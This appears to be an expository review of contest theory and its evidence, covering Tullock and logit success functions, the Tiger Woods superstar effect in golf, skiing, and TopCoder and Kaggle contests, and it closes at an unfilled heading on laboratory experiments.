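In every Tullock contest, the chances depend on the ratio of outputs. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared this with contests in which they depend on the difference. The usual version of the difference form is the logit:

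$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu\,(y_1-y_2)}}$$

Here μ, like *r*, sets how strongly effort decides the winner. If μ is 0.05, a lead of 10 units gives a 62 percent chance of winning, whether the outputs are 110 and 100 or 10 and 0. In a raffle, outputs of 110 and 100 give the leader only a 52 percent chance, while outputs of 10 and 0 make the leader certain to win.

In *Contest Success Functions*, Skaperdas (1996) derived both forms from axioms, or general properties that a contest might have. Both forms assume that two contestants who swap outputs also swap chances of winning, and that a third contestant's output has no effect on the relative chances of the other two (the property Corchón questioned with the sports league). Multiplying everyone's output by the same number leaves the chances unchanged in the ratio form, whereas adding the same amount to everyone's output does so in the difference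 form.

Neither axiom is obviously right. If two armies of 2,000 and 1,000 soldiers each get 100,000 more, the difference form gives the larger army the same chance of winning as before, which is hard to believe. The ratio form gives a contestant with no output no chance against a rival who makes the slightest effort, which is equally hard to believe when the contestant is an established company that skips one year's research.

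The choice of contest model has a large effect on discouragement. In the logit contest, one more unit of output adds the same amount to either firm's chance of winning. Two firms with different unit costs therefore can't both reach the point where the gain from another unit equals its cost. Suppose the prize is 100, μ is 0.05, and the firms pay 1 and 2 per unit. The stronger firm produces 19.2 units and wins 72 percent of the time, while the weaker firm spends nothing and wins the other 28 percent. In a raffle with the same costs, each firm would spend 22.2.

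In *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, Ewerhart and Sun find a similar result for any number of contestants who value the prize differently. When luck has a large or moderate influence, at most one of them makes any effort. When luck has little influence, there are many equilibria, and some contestants choose their efforts at random.

### Estimating *r* from results

To estimate *r*, a researcher needs records of many contests that show who won and how much effort and ability each side had. If output is ability times effort, the Tullock formula becomes

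$$\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2} = r\left(\ln\frac{\text{effort}_1}{\text{effort}_2} + \ln\frac{\text{ability}_1}{\text{ability}_2}\right)$$

If the side making twice as much effort wins 60 of 100 contests between equally able sides, its odds of winning are 1.5 to 1 and *r* is ln 1.5/ln 2, or 0.58. With so few contests, though, the true winning rate could easily be anywhere from 50 to 70 percent, so *r* could be from about 0 to 1.2. With 10,000 contests and the same winning rate, the range for *r* would narrow to between 0.53 and 0.64.

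The mix of results matters as well as the number. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, explain that if one group of competitors wins every match against another, the gap between the groups has no finite estimate, because a larger gap always fits the results better. They also cite the economist Uwe Sunde's advice to prefer contests between two individuals, since some members of a team may leave the work to others, and some sides in a contest of three or more may form an alliance.

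Estimates of *r* that leave out ability can be useless even with unlimited data. Two firms that value the contract equally and differ only in cost spend the same amount in equilibrium. The lower-cost firm wins more often, but because both spend the same, a researcher who sees only budgets and winners learns nothing about *r*.

Now suppose the stronger firm gets twice as much output per dollar as its rival and also values the contract twice as highly, perhaps because it can resell the design. It spends twice as much as its rival and produces four times as much. If the true *r* is 0.5, its odds of winning are 2 to 1. A researcher who attributes those odds entirely to the doubled spending will conclude that *r* is 1. For a firm facing a rival eight times as able, the researcher would then predict a 60 percent cut in effort instead of the correct 23 percent.

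Contestants also adjust their effort depending on whether they are ahead, so a simple regression of results on effort doesn't isolate how much effort helps them win. For example, a basketball team with a large lead rests its best players. The data therefore include easy wins with little effort at the end, which can make effort look less useful than it is.

One remedy is an instrumental variable, something that changes a contestant's effort and is related to the result only through that effort. A research tax credit available in only one firm's region might qualify, provided the region did not introduce it because the firm was struggling. Jia and colleagues note that researchers studying civil conflict have used rainfall as an instrument.

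Another remedy is to drop the contests in which effort probably responded to the score. In a study of NBA basketball, Jia removed games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters. He also removed games played after March 31, when some teams already knew whether they would reach the playoffs. The first deletion may create a new bias. The stronger team presumably won most of the lopsided games, so removing them could make strength seem to matter less than it does.

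According to Jia and colleagues, Hwang's *Contest Success Functions* (2009) proposed using the number of soldiers as a proxy for effort in battles. But morale, intelligence and supply also help decide battles, and they are hard to measure. If better-supplied armies also tend to be larger, the estimated effect of army size will include some of the effect of supply.

Jia and colleagues found far less empirical than theoretical work on contest success functions, and their survey gives no value of *r* for any kind of contest. They also report that researchers have had great trouble telling the standard forms apart. One comparison using baseball results from 1986 found little difference between the models it tried. When a researcher infers each team's strength from its results alone, the ratio form and the logit are the same model, with strength on a different scale. Only separate measurements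 of effort, at high and low levels, could distinguish them. The choice of form matters because, in the example above, the weaker firm spends 22.2 under one form and nothing under the other.

### Research and development

No direct estimate of *r* for research and development seems to exist. Jia and colleagues report none, and Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, chooses the equivalent number for AI laboratories to make the model reproduce an assumed level of research. Estimating *r* is hard because each research race happens only once, often between several firms, and their budgets for it may be secret.

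Baye and Hoppe, as summarised by Jia and colleagues, showed that two simple models of research are equivalent to Tullock contests. In one, each firm pays for a number of independent experiments and the best result wins. A firm's chance of winning is then its share of all the experiments, so *r* is 1. In the other, the first firm to make a discovery wins, and *r* measures how quickly a firm's rate of discovery grows with its spending. If doubling the budget raises that rate by 41 percent, *r* is 0.5. The equivalence holds only when *r* is at most 1 and firms care little about delay.

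If *r* for research is between 0.5 and 1, the table implies that a single rival twice as able would reduce a firm's spending by 3 to 11 percent, and one eight times as able would reduce it by 23 to 60 percent. Both ranges assume that one firm's research never helps another's.

Sorokin and Matros argue that the effect of a leader's research on a follower's depends on how well firms can keep their discoveries to themselves. With strong patents, more research by the leader makes the follower's research less effective. If discoveries leak through imitation, reverse engineering or staff who change jobs, the leader's research can make the follower's more effective. A Tullock contest cannot represent this second case, whatever the value of *r*.

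## Golfers facing Tiger Woods

The best-known field test of the superstar effect comes from the PGA Tour, the main circuit for male professional golfers in the United States. A typical tournament has four rounds of 18 holes, played one a day, and the golfer with the fewest total strokes wins. About 150 golfers start, and roughly half are eliminated after the second round without prize money.

Around 2000, Tiger Woods was far better than anyone else on the tour. Connolly and Rendleman (2008, *Dominance, Intimidation, and ‘Choking’ on the PGA Tour*) estimated how well each of 253 golfers would normally have played in every round between 1998 and 2001. The average winner had to beat his normal level by nearly ten strokes over a tournament, whereas Woods could have won three tournaments in 2000 by playing at his normal level. Brown (2011, *Quitters Never Win*) examined whether other golfers played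 worse in tournaments that Woods entered.

### The same golfer with and without Woods

Average scores are a poor guide to Woods's effect on his rivals. Babington and colleagues, who later repeated Brown's study, found that the world's top 20 golfers averaged 7.6 strokes under par (a course's standard score) in tournaments without Woods, but only 1.6 under par in tournaments with him. However, as Connolly and Rendleman note in *What It Takes*, Woods mostly entered the majors, golf's four most important championships, and other tournaments with very strong fields. The gap may only reflect harder courses at those tournaments.

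Brown therefore compared each golfer's scores on the same course between years when Woods played there and years when he didn't. She also adjusted for the weather, the prize money, the strength of the rest of the field and the size of the television audience. On average, golfers took about 0.2 more strokes in the first round when Woods was playing, and about 0.8 more over the whole tournament.

When Woods played, golfers in the world's top 20 took 0.596 more strokes in the first round (standard error 0.281) and 1.358 more over the tournament (standard error 0.726). The standard error shows how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance. Researchers usually want an estimate to be about twice its standard error before they rule out an effect of zero. The first-round estimate meets this threshold, and the tournament estimate falls slightly short. When Brown left out the majors, the first-round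 effect was still 0.54 strokes, but the tournament effect for the top 20 was not statistically significant.

These effects are large for golf, where fewer than two strokes usually separate first place from second, but small compared with the raw gap. In Babington and colleagues' data, similar adjustments reduce the gap for the top 20 from six strokes to about one. If the adjustments miss even a fifth of what makes Woods's tournaments harder, the error is as large as the effect.

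Brown also calculated how much the effect she estimated was worth to Woods in prize money. *The Superstar Effect* (2012), a blog post, quotes her results. If every ranked rival had played one stroke better in Woods's tournaments between 1999 and 2006, his prize money would have fallen from $54.4 million to $48.4 million. In 34 of the 136 tournaments, the one-stroke improvement would have made no difference to him because no rival was close enough.

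A single rival had much less to gain. An average ranked golfer who played one stroke better in every tournament against Woods would have added about $28,000 to his total earnings of $3.4 million over the whole period. A stroke was worth about $10,000 per tournament to Davis Love III, who reportedly charged $100,000 for a day's appearance at a corporate event. Brown uses these figures to explain why golfers might not make the extra effort. But Woods's presence could discourage them only if a stroke was worth more in the tournaments he skipped, and the figures don't show that it was.

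### Less effort or more nerves

A golfer can make less effort by practising less, not studying the course beforehand, or taking less care over the wind and the choice of club. Scores don't show effort directly, so Brown had to rule out other reasons why golfers might play worse against Woods.

One possible explanation, that golfers took more risks to keep up with Woods, does not fit Brown's results. Risky shots should lead to more very good holes and more very bad ones, but Brown found significantly fewer of both when Woods played, according to a University of Chicago press release, *Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011). Golfers made fewer eagles (two strokes better than par) and fewer double bogeys (two strokes worse).

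Another possible explanation is that organisers made their courses harder when Woods was playing, but that should have hurt every golfer's scores. Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons* (2009), which describes an earlier version of the study, reports Brown's evidence against this explanation. Golfers with automatic entry to the tour's events scored nearly a stroke worse in Woods's tournaments, while those who had to qualify for each event, and had little chance of winning, scored about the same as usual.

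Brown also found that the effect was large while Woods was playing well and disappeared when he was in a slump. This is some of her best evidence, because an organiser has no obvious reason to make a course easier when Woods loses form. But it doesn't separate lack of effort from nerves, because Woods in top form was harder to beat and probably also more frightening. Several tour players told Brown they weren't surprised by her results, and a few thought the cause was trying too hard.

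If nerves were the cause, golfers playing alongside Woods should suffer most. Connolly and Rendleman found that golfers in his group scored 0.462 strokes per round worse than normal, and 0.857 worse on the last day. But the effect was only 0.389 strokes, not statistically distinguishable from zero, when Woods and his partner were in the final group, where the leaders play. There were only 31 such cases, so this is weak evidence that golfers coped better when they had the most to lose.

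In the last two rounds, organisers group golfers by their scores so far, so Woods's partners are not chosen at random. In the first two, the tour assigns golfers to groups of three at random within broad categories of past success. *Peer Effects in the Workplace* (Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo, 2007) used these random groups to test whether a better partner affects a golfer's score. Its preferred estimate rules out an effect larger than 0.045 strokes for each stroke by which the partner is better. Connolly and Rendleman report that the study also found Woods's partners played 0.354 strokes per round better than average, a difference that could easily be chance. The study covered 2002, 2005 and 2006, so the two results may differ because golfers had become used to Woods.

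Comparing golfers in Woods's group with the rest of the field can reveal nerves, or something that a golfer learns by watching Woods play, but not discouragement that affects the whole field. A golfer in his group and a golfer playing three holes behind both have to beat him to win the tournament, so both lose the same chance of winning when he enters. Babington and colleagues nevertheless treat the random groups as a reason to doubt the superstar effect, on the grounds that if Woods doesn't bother the golfers next to him, he is unlikely to bother the rest. If anything, Guryan and colleagues' result strengthens Brown's case, because it makes nerves a less likely explanation for her findings.

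Connolly and Rendleman also estimated Woods's effect on the whole field and found only 0.051 strokes per round. That is about 0.2 strokes over four rounds (they print 0.24), a quarter of Brown's figure. Their estimate is probably too low, because they first adjusted for each day's course difficulty, which they inferred from everyone's scores that day. If Woods made the whole field play worse, most of his effect would be counted as course difficulty.

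### What second place is worth

A PGA Tour event has many prizes, whereas in the raffle for the engineering contract, a contestant's spending depended on its chance of winning a single prize. The winner of a Tour event gets 18 percent of the prize money, the runner-up 10.8 percent, and the golfer in 70th place 0.2 percent.

Szymanski and Valletti showed in 2005 how much difference a second prize can make. Babington and colleagues retell their example, in which two economists race the sprinter Usain Bolt. If there is only one prize, the economists have little reason to run, but a prize for second place gives them a reason to compete with each other.

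Their model has three contestants in a raffle. One draw decides first place, and another between the remaining two decides second. Suppose the total prize money is 100. If the contestants are equally able and the winner takes everything, each spends 22.2. If the money is instead split in the same proportion as golf's top two prizes, the winner gets 62.5 and the runner-up gets 37.5. Each contestant then spends 16, because winning matters less.

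If one contestant is so able that the other two have almost no chance of beating him, their spending falls almost to zero when there is a single prize. With two prizes, they compete for the second, worth 37.5, and each spends about 9.4. The second prize reduces effort among equals, but it keeps the weaker contestants trying when there is a star. Moving money from second prize to first would discourage them further.

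This suggests that the best golfers should react most to Woods. For someone who might otherwise have won, his presence can reduce the prize from 18 percent of the prize money to 10.8 percent. Someone in the middle of the field loses very little by finishing one place lower. Brown notes that the prizes for 40th and 41st place at an average regular event differ by less than 1,000 dollars. Her finding that the effect was largest among top players fits this. Winning may also be worth more than the prize money, because golfers get most of their income from advertising and endorsements, and those contracts are easier to get after a win.

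### Shared conditions and missing tournaments

Brown's first-round estimates use almost 35,000 scores, but these come from only 269 tournaments. All the golfers in a tournament play on the same grass, in much the same weather and with the holes in the same places, though the organisers move the holes each day. Connolly and Rendleman estimate that the hardest round between 1998 and 2001 was almost 11 strokes harder than the easiest. If the holes are in awkward places in a week when Woods is playing, 150 scores get worse together for a reason unrelated to him.

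A researcher who treats those 150 scores as independent will be much too confident. If shared conditions cause 5 percent of the variation in scores that remains after the adjustments, the 150 scores contain roughly as much information about Woods's effect as 18 independent scores would.

Statisticians deal with this by clustering, calculating the standard error on the assumption that scores in the same group may go up or down together. Brown grouped the scores of each golfer within each year, which allows for a golfer having a good or bad season but not for a tournament being easier or harder in a particular week. Connolly and Rendleman objected to this grouping in a 2014 comment on her paper, which Babington and colleagues summarise. They also found that she had left out tournaments that met her own criteria. When they added these and grouped the scores by tournament, the superstar effect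 was no longer statistically significant.

Brown had partly anticipated the objection. She reports in a footnote that her findings were qualitatively similar when she changed the clustering. This probably means the broad pattern held, but the footnote doesn't show how much larger the standard errors became.

Babington and colleagues then repeated the analysis for 1999 to 2006, first with a sample as close to Brown's as they could make it and then with the missing tournaments included. The table shows how many extra strokes golfers took when Woods played, with standard errors in brackets. Brown's column gives her original estimates, and the other two columns allow for both good seasons and hard weeks.

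| | Brown | Repeat of Brown's sample | Full sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, top 20 | 0.596 (0.281) | 0.868 (0.359) | 0.680 (0.350) |
| First round, ranked 21–200 | 0.161 (0.113) | 0.329 (0.206) | 0.174 (0.216) |
| Tournament, top 20 | 1.358 (0.726) | 1.170 (1.062) | 1.092 (1.028) |
| Tournament, ranked 21–200 | 0.804 (0.318) | 0.119 (0.736) | 0.056 (0.693) |

The first-round effect on top golfers holds up better than Babington and colleagues' summary suggests. They write that they can't reject the possibility that a superstar has no effect on high-ranked competitors. But they do reject it for the first round in their repeat of Brown's sample, and narrowly fail to in the full sample. Both first-round estimates are larger than Brown's.

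The tournament estimates are much weaker. The estimate for the top 20 is still about a stroke, but the true effect could plausibly be between a gain of 0.9 strokes and a loss of 3.1. For golfers ranked 21 to 200, Brown's effect almost disappears. Babington and colleagues suggest that this may be because they had no television figures. Connolly and Rendleman had those figures and could reproduce Brown's tournament results until they changed the sample and the clustering.

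Comparing the top 20 with lower-ranked golfers avoids much of the problem with shared conditions, because an awkward hole position affects everyone in the tournament and should largely cancel out. In the full sample, Woods's presence raised first-round scores by about half a stroke more for the top 20 than for golfers ranked 21 to 200. A rough calculation from the published figures gives this difference a standard error of about 0.3, so it is suggestive at best.

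Babington and colleagues also found evidence against the effect when they measured ability by top-ten finishes in the previous two seasons instead of by world ranking. Golfers with more of these finishes did no worse than others in the first round when Woods was there. The largest plausible loss was only 0.3 strokes for ten additional top-ten finishes.

The effect also seems to vary from day to day. In the full sample, top golfers took 0.68 extra strokes in the first round, 0.34 in the third and 0.17 in the fourth, but slightly fewer than usual in the second. A golfer who had practised less for the tournament should have played worse on both of the first two days. But the daily estimates are imprecise, and the true effect could be the same in every round, perhaps a quarter of a stroke.

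So top golfers more likely than not started slightly worse when Woods was in the field. It is much less certain that they finished worse, and how much less they tried is unknown. Even 0.68 strokes is only about 1 percent of a round's score, but at this level a small difference in score may take a lot of work. Between 1998 and 2001, Woods's normal score was only about one stroke per round better than David Duval's, the next best golfer.

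### Women golfers and skiers

If the superstar effect is general, it should also appear among the rivals of other dominant athletes. In 2012, Tanaka and Ishino reported a similar result from Japanese golf. Babington and colleagues looked for the effect among the rivals of Annika Sörenstam in women's golf and of Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn in alpine skiing. Like Brown, they compared each rival's results at the same venue with and without the star competing.

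Skiing seems like a good sport in which to look for discouragement, because the winner of a World Cup race got about a third of the prize money and usually only the first ten finishers got any. Maier's closest rival in the 2000–01 season earned 44 percent as much as he did, and Vonn's in 2012 earned 50 percent as much as she did. In golf, Woods's closest rival in 2005 earned 75 percent as much as he did.

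Babington and colleagues found no significant effect on the top-ranked rivals of any of the three stars once they allowed for shared conditions. The ranges in the table below come from their estimates and standard errors, and each has about a 95 percent chance of containing the true effect. Positive numbers mean rivals did worse when the star competed.

| Star and event | Estimated effect on top rivals | Plausible range |
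|---|---|---|
| Sörenstam, first round | 0.12 strokes | −0.72 to 0.96 |
| Sörenstam, tournament | −0.57 strokes | −2.39 to 1.25 |
| Maier, downhill | 1.3 seconds | −3.0 to 5.5 |
| Maier, super-G | 0.4 seconds | −2.5 to 3.3 |
| Maier, giant slalom | 1.5 seconds | −2.6 to 5.5 |
| Vonn, downhill | −0.9 seconds | −7.9 to 6.0 |
| Vonn, super-G | 0.7 seconds | −2.9 to 4.3 |

The skiing results are too imprecise to count against the superstar effect. In the downhill races that Maier entered, the average top-ten skier finished 2.6 seconds ahead of the average skier from outside the top 50. The estimate of Maier's effect doesn't rule out that he slowed the top ten by twice that gap. The estimates are imprecise because snow and gate positions change from race to race, which affects everyone's time, and Babington and colleagues had only 90 to 151 races in each event.

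Babington and colleagues do report one clear effect in skiing, among weaker athletes. When Maier entered a downhill, skiers ranked 11 to 50 were about 5 percentage points more likely to finish the race, and skiers ranked lower were about 8 points more likely. They suggest that lower-ranked athletes perform better when there is a star. But the same skiers had slower times, although the difference could be chance. Skiing more cautiously would produce both results, and a skier who has given up on beating Maier might well be more cautious.

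Sörenstam's rivals provide the best evidence against a general effect. Over a whole tournament, the range narrowly excludes Brown's estimate for the top 20 men, a loss of 1.36 strokes, but includes her estimate of 0.8 strokes for golfers in general. The first-round range also includes her estimate of 0.6 strokes for the top 20. The results don't show that Woods was a special case, or that men and women react differently to a star. The first-round estimates for the two stars' top rivals, 0.68 and 0.12 strokes, differ by 0.56, with a standard error of about 0.55.

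## Programmers and data scientists in online contests

TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests online, has come close to running the same contest many times at once with slightly different competitors. This makes it much easier to separate the effect of a rival from the effect of a hard contest than it is in golf, where each tournament happens once, with one field of golfers and one set of hole positions.

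In the weekly TopCoder contests that researchers have studied, several hundred programmers at a time had 75 minutes to solve three problems. TopCoder divided them into virtual rooms of up to 20 people, partly because it thought a single huge field would discourage people. Every room got the same problems, but programmers competed mainly against the others in their own room. A problem was typically worth 250, 500 or 1,000 points, and its value began to fall as soon as a programmer opened it. Software then tested each solution, and a wrong one scored nothing.

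Only a minority of these contests paid cash, with the top two programmers in each room winning an average of about 110 dollars each. But everyone received a public rating, calculated like a chess rating, which companies such as Google and Microsoft used to find recruits. Programmers could see the names of everyone in their room, colour-coded by rating, so they knew immediately if they were competing against someone strong.

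### More rivals, lower scores

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, analysed TopCoder's upper division from 2001 to 2007. They counted each problem in each room as one contest, which gave 9,661 contests on 645 problems. Almost all rooms had 15 to 20 programmers. The numbers varied partly because some people registered and then didn't turn up. Those people can't have been avoiding strong rivals, because they didn't yet know who would be in their room.

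Boudreau and colleagues compared rooms working on the same problem and adjusted for the programmers' ratings. Each additional programmer lowered a room's average score by 4.6 points (standard error 0.7), from a typical average of 283. Five more would lower it by about 23 points, or 8 percent. In a raffle between equals, going from 15 contestants to 20 would cut each one's effort by 24 percent, but nobody knows how much a given drop in effort lowers a programmer's score.

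A larger room could also lower scores because more rivals would be checking each programmer's solutions for errors. They had 15 minutes to do this after the coding ended, and anyone who found an error wiped out the other programmer's points for that problem. But Boudreau and colleagues found almost the same drop in the scores from before this phase, so the checking can't explain the drop. It was also about as large in contests without prize money, which suggests that programmers cared about their rank or rating at least as much as the cash.

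Before the adjustment for ratings, the estimated drop was 9.2 points, twice the adjusted figure. The larger rooms must therefore have contained weaker programmers on average, which shouldn't happen if assignment were random. TopCoder had filled rooms in order of rating in some of the early contests, and it settled on random assignment only in 2004. The drop was still statistically significant in the later contests alone.

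The best score in each room hardly changed. It fell by 0.9 points for each additional programmer, with a standard error of 1.5, so the true effect could easily be zero.

### Average effort and the best result

A sponsor who needs one good program cares about the best entry, not the average one. Suppose a problem has a clever solution worth 1,000 points and an obvious one worth 200. Five programmers work on it separately, and each has a 10 percent chance of finding the clever solution and otherwise submits the obvious one. The average entry scores 280. The chance that at least one programmer finds the clever solution is 41 percent, so the best entry scores 528 on average.

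Now suppose there are ten programmers, and the extra competition makes everyone try a little less, so each one's chance of finding the clever solution falls to 8 percent. The average score drops to 264, but the chance that at least one of them finds it rises to 57 percent, and the best score rises to 652. Each programmer's chance could fall almost to 5 percent before the sponsor would do better with five programmers.

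This works only because the programmers may succeed or fail independently. If everyone already knows how to solve the problem and scores 280 in a group of five but 264 in a group of ten, the best score and the average both fall by 16 points.

To test this, Boudreau and colleagues used the number of categories a problem fell into as a measure of its uncertainty. TopCoder's staff had labelled every problem with one or more of 16 categories, such as geometry or graph theory. About half had a single label, and programmers could usually solve these by a standard method. In one, they had to calculate how many playing cards it would take to build an overhanging bridge of a given length, and 82 percent of the 264 submissions were correct. Problems with several labels more often required a new approach. One about basketball strategy combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338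 programmers who opened it, 47 solved it.

The table shows how many points each additional programmer added or took away.

| Type of problem | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| One category | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Several categories | −2.3 | +2.2 |

Boudreau and colleagues conclude that additional competitors improve the best result on uncertain problems, but the evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. The gain is 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9 by a rough calculation from their published standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for the loss on single-category problems and for the difference between the two types of problem.

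The number of categories may also partly measure difficulty. If most people fail to solve a problem, they score zero however many rivals they have, so adding rivals can lower the average score only slightly. Boudreau and colleagues checked whether the top-rated programmer in a room was less likely to win when a problem had more categories, as should happen if more categories make the result less predictable. The chance fell by about 7 percent per category, but the estimate was not statistically significant.

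### Why the best may try harder

An average can also hide opposite responses among programmers. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, looked for such differences in 14,042 results from 2,775 programmers across 755 rooms, all with cash prizes, between 2005 and 2007.

By then, TopCoder was assigning programmers to rooms at random. The size of a room also depended largely on luck, because TopCoder opened as few rooms as it could with a limit of 20 people per room. If 200 programmers registered, it opened ten rooms of 20, but if 201 registered, it opened eleven rooms of 18 or 19.

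When a room grew from 17 to 19 people, the lowest-rated programmers scored about the same, those with middling ratings scored lower, and the very best scored higher. Among the middling programmers, the loss grew with skill up to a point, then shrank. The average score fell because only about 5 percent of the results came from programmers skilled enough to gain from a bigger room.

This is the pattern that Boudreau and colleagues expected from a model that Moldovanu and Sela published in 2001. It is an all-pay auction in which contestants know their own ability but not their rivals'. A simple version has one prize of 100 dollars, and each contestant is equally likely to be at any percentile of ability. Someone at the 50th percentile pays twice as much for a unit of output as the ablest possible contestant, someone at the 25th pays four times as much, and so on. If *a* is a contestant's percentile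 written as a fraction and *n* is the number of contestants, then

$$\text{spending} = 100 \times \frac{n-1}{n} \times a^{\,n-1}$$

The last term is the contestant's chance of winning, which requires all *n* − 1 rivals to be less able. The table shows what contestants spend when there are two and when there are five.

| Percentile of ability | Two contestants | Five contestants | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
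| 10th | 5.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |
| 25th | 12.5 | 0.3 | −12.2 |
| 50th | 25.0 | 5.0 | −20.0 |
| 75th | 37.5 | 25.3 | −12.2 |
| 90th | 45.0 | 52.5 | +7.5 |
| 99th | 49.5 | 76.8 | +27.3 |

The weakest contestants put so little effort into a contest against one rival that they have little to cut when there are four. A contestant of middling ability nearly gives up, because their chance of winning falls from one in two to one in sixteen. A contestant at the 99th percentile is still very likely to win if nobody overtakes them, but the strongest of four rivals is at the 80th percentile on average, compared with the 50th for a single rival. The favourite therefore has to produce more to stay safely ahead, and has enough to gain from winning to make that worthwhile.

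Boudreau and colleagues also used a fitted version of this model to predict scores for room sizes outside the range they had observed. They predicted that increasing rooms from 14 people to 25 would lower the average score by 41 points and raise the maximum by 386. The predicted rise in the maximum is hard to believe because it comes to 35 points for each additional programmer, or about 12 on each of the three problems. In the contests studied by Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, an increase of more than about 2 points per problem in a room's best score was unlikely. The samples differ, but the measured results are a better guide than the simulation.

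### Strong opponents and familiar rivals

The study with Menietti compares larger rooms with smaller ones. It doesn't compare rooms that have a star with rooms that don't, although Babington and colleagues cite it as evidence that star programmers make less skilled ones try less.

The study with Lacetera comes closer to a test because its adjustment for skill includes the rating of the strongest programmer in each room. In otherwise similar rooms, a stronger top programmer made no measurable difference to the median score. But average scores were lower in lopsided rooms, where a few programmers were far better than the rest, by about 11 points for a typical difference in lopsidedness. Discouragement could explain this gap, but if two rooms have the same average rating, the typical programmer in the lopsided one is weaker and would score lower anyway.

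*When Rivalry Backfires* (2025) studies opponents with a shared history, using programming contests with 16,846 participants and more than 4.6 million encounters. On average, programmers did better when chance placed them among existing rivals. As with larger rooms, whether this helped or harmed them depended on ability. Skilled programmers gained more, while less skilled ones did worse. Because a familiar rival isn't necessarily a dominant one, the study doesn't show what happens when a star arrives.

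### Falling behind on Kaggle

TopCoder contests had a fixed length of 75 minutes, so a discouraged programmer would mostly appear in the data as having submitted worse code or none. On Kaggle, a platform for data science contests, a discouraged team can also submit less often or quit, and the records show when it does.

In a Kaggle contest, teams use data to predict something, such as which hotel a customer will book. They can submit predictions repeatedly, and each submission gets a score on a public leaderboard. Kaggle calculates that score from only part of the test data and uses the rest to decide the final ranking, so teams can't win just by tuning their predictions to the leaderboard. Still, in 79 percent of the contests that Lemus and Marshall (2020) examined in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, the eventual winner was among the top three on the public leaderboard.

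Their data cover 57 contests with an average of 894 teams and a prize of about $30,000. A typical contest lasted nearly three months. Teams made 842,089 submissions in all, and about 6 percent were a team's last.

Teams that had fallen behind were more likely to stop submitting. When a team was one standard deviation further behind the leader, its submission was 2.8 percentage points more likely to be its last, a large increase on the baseline of 6 percent. However, being behind made almost no difference for the roughly one quarter of teams with the best scores.

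Sometimes a team suddenly raised the top score by a clear margin. Lemus and Marshall compared the number of submissions shortly before and after these leaps and found that submissions fell by 2.2 percent overall. Teams that finished in the top ten made about 5 percent more submissions after a leap, while the others made about 4 percent fewer.

Lemus and Marshall identified strong teams by how they finished, so this result may not show the TopCoder pattern of strong contestants fighting back and weak ones giving up. A team that keeps submitting has more chances to reach the top ten than one that quits early. Persistence may therefore have made these teams strong, rather than the other way round. TopCoder's ratings avoid this problem because they come from earlier contests.

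A leap in score makes the prize harder for others to win, but it also shows everyone that a better score is possible. That could encourage a team that had thought there was nothing left to improve.

### Leaderboards with a discouraging message

Lemus and Marshall found that hiding the leaderboard would probably make teams do less work. One might expect the opposite if trailing teams quit when they see how far behind they are.

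Every contest in their data had a leaderboard, so they built a model of how teams decide whether to continue and used it to calculate what would have happened without a leaderboard. They estimate that the leaderboard raised the number of submissions by 21 percent on average and the best score by 1.7 percent. Stronger teams made most of the additional submissions. A team that can't see its rivals' scores may stop because it wrongly believes it has done enough, or because it doesn't want to keep working on new attempts when it knows so little about its chances. The benefit was larger when attempts took more work relative to the prize, and when the strong teams' scores varied so much that the leader often changed.

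However, Lemus and Marshall fitted the model only to the best-scoring quarter of teams. The 21 percent figure therefore excludes most of the teams most likely to give up.

Their experiment is more convincing on this point. They set up 44 otherwise identical contests for students at the University of Illinois and chose half at random to have a public leaderboard. The contests with a leaderboard drew significantly more submissions and had better winning scores. So a visible lead can discourage the teams behind it even though showing the standings increases total activity, at least among students.

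Theory offers one way both could be true. *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures* (Hinnosaar, 2019) studies contests in which players choose their effort one after another and the organiser decides which earlier choices they can see. Three equal firms in a raffle for 100 million dollars spend 22.2 million each if they all choose in secret. If one firm chooses first and the other two see its choice, it spends 37.5 million to discourage them. They cut their spending to 18.8 million each, but total spending rises from 66.7 to 75 million. If the third firm can also see what the second has spent, the total rises to 78.9 million.

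This probably didn't happen on Kaggle, though. Teams trying to scare off rivals would submit their best work early, but about a fifth of all submissions arrived in the last tenth of the contest, and leaps in the top score came at a steady rate throughout. Lemus and Marshall suggest that teams often couldn't tell they had a breakthrough until Kaggle had scored it.

Sponsors may have better ways to keep trailing teams interested than hiding the standings. In *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, Lemus and Marshall (2025) point out that sponsors usually award all the money according to the final ranking, and propose prizes that also depend on what happens during the contest. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that such prizes can significantly improve the results, using both a model and a randomised trial.

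### Different work, or no entry at all

The number of submissions doesn't show whether contestants are still trying anything new. A logo designer who faces strong competition might submit as many designs as before but only make small changes to an old one. Brox and Goller report that economist Daniel Gross's 2020 study of commercial logo contests found a non-linear effect of competition on creative work, meaning that the effect of more competition depends on how much there already is.

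Contestants can also respond by forming teams. *Teamwork in Contests*, a 2023 paper by Lemus and Marshall, finds that teams on an online platform are more likely to form when competitive pressure is greater. When two contestants merge, the number of active contestants falls by one, so someone who looked only at that number could think one of them had given up.

Staying away is the hardest response to measure, because people who never enter leave no scores. On Kaggle, new teams joined at a roughly constant rate throughout each contest, even when others had been on the leaderboard for weeks. That doesn't show how many would have joined if nobody had been ahead. In the student experiment, contests with and without a leaderboard attracted about the same number of participants, but this only tests whether students avoid a visible ranking, not a dominant rival.

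Artificial intelligence has since made entering much easier. *When Everyone Can Submit* (2026) reports that competition increased sharply after the release of ChatGPT in one of Kaggle's contest series and on Freelancer, a marketplace where clients run design and other contests. Organisers now struggle to evaluate all the entries, and many admit only people with good enough ratings or results in a qualifying round. The paper warns that excluding too many people could also weaken effort, because those who remain would find the prize easier to win. The TopCoder results for the most able programmers are consistent with this warning. But those results come from a time when every entry took a person real work, and a rival who can produce an entry in minutes with a language model may not have the same effect.

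## Laboratory experiments with unequal contestants

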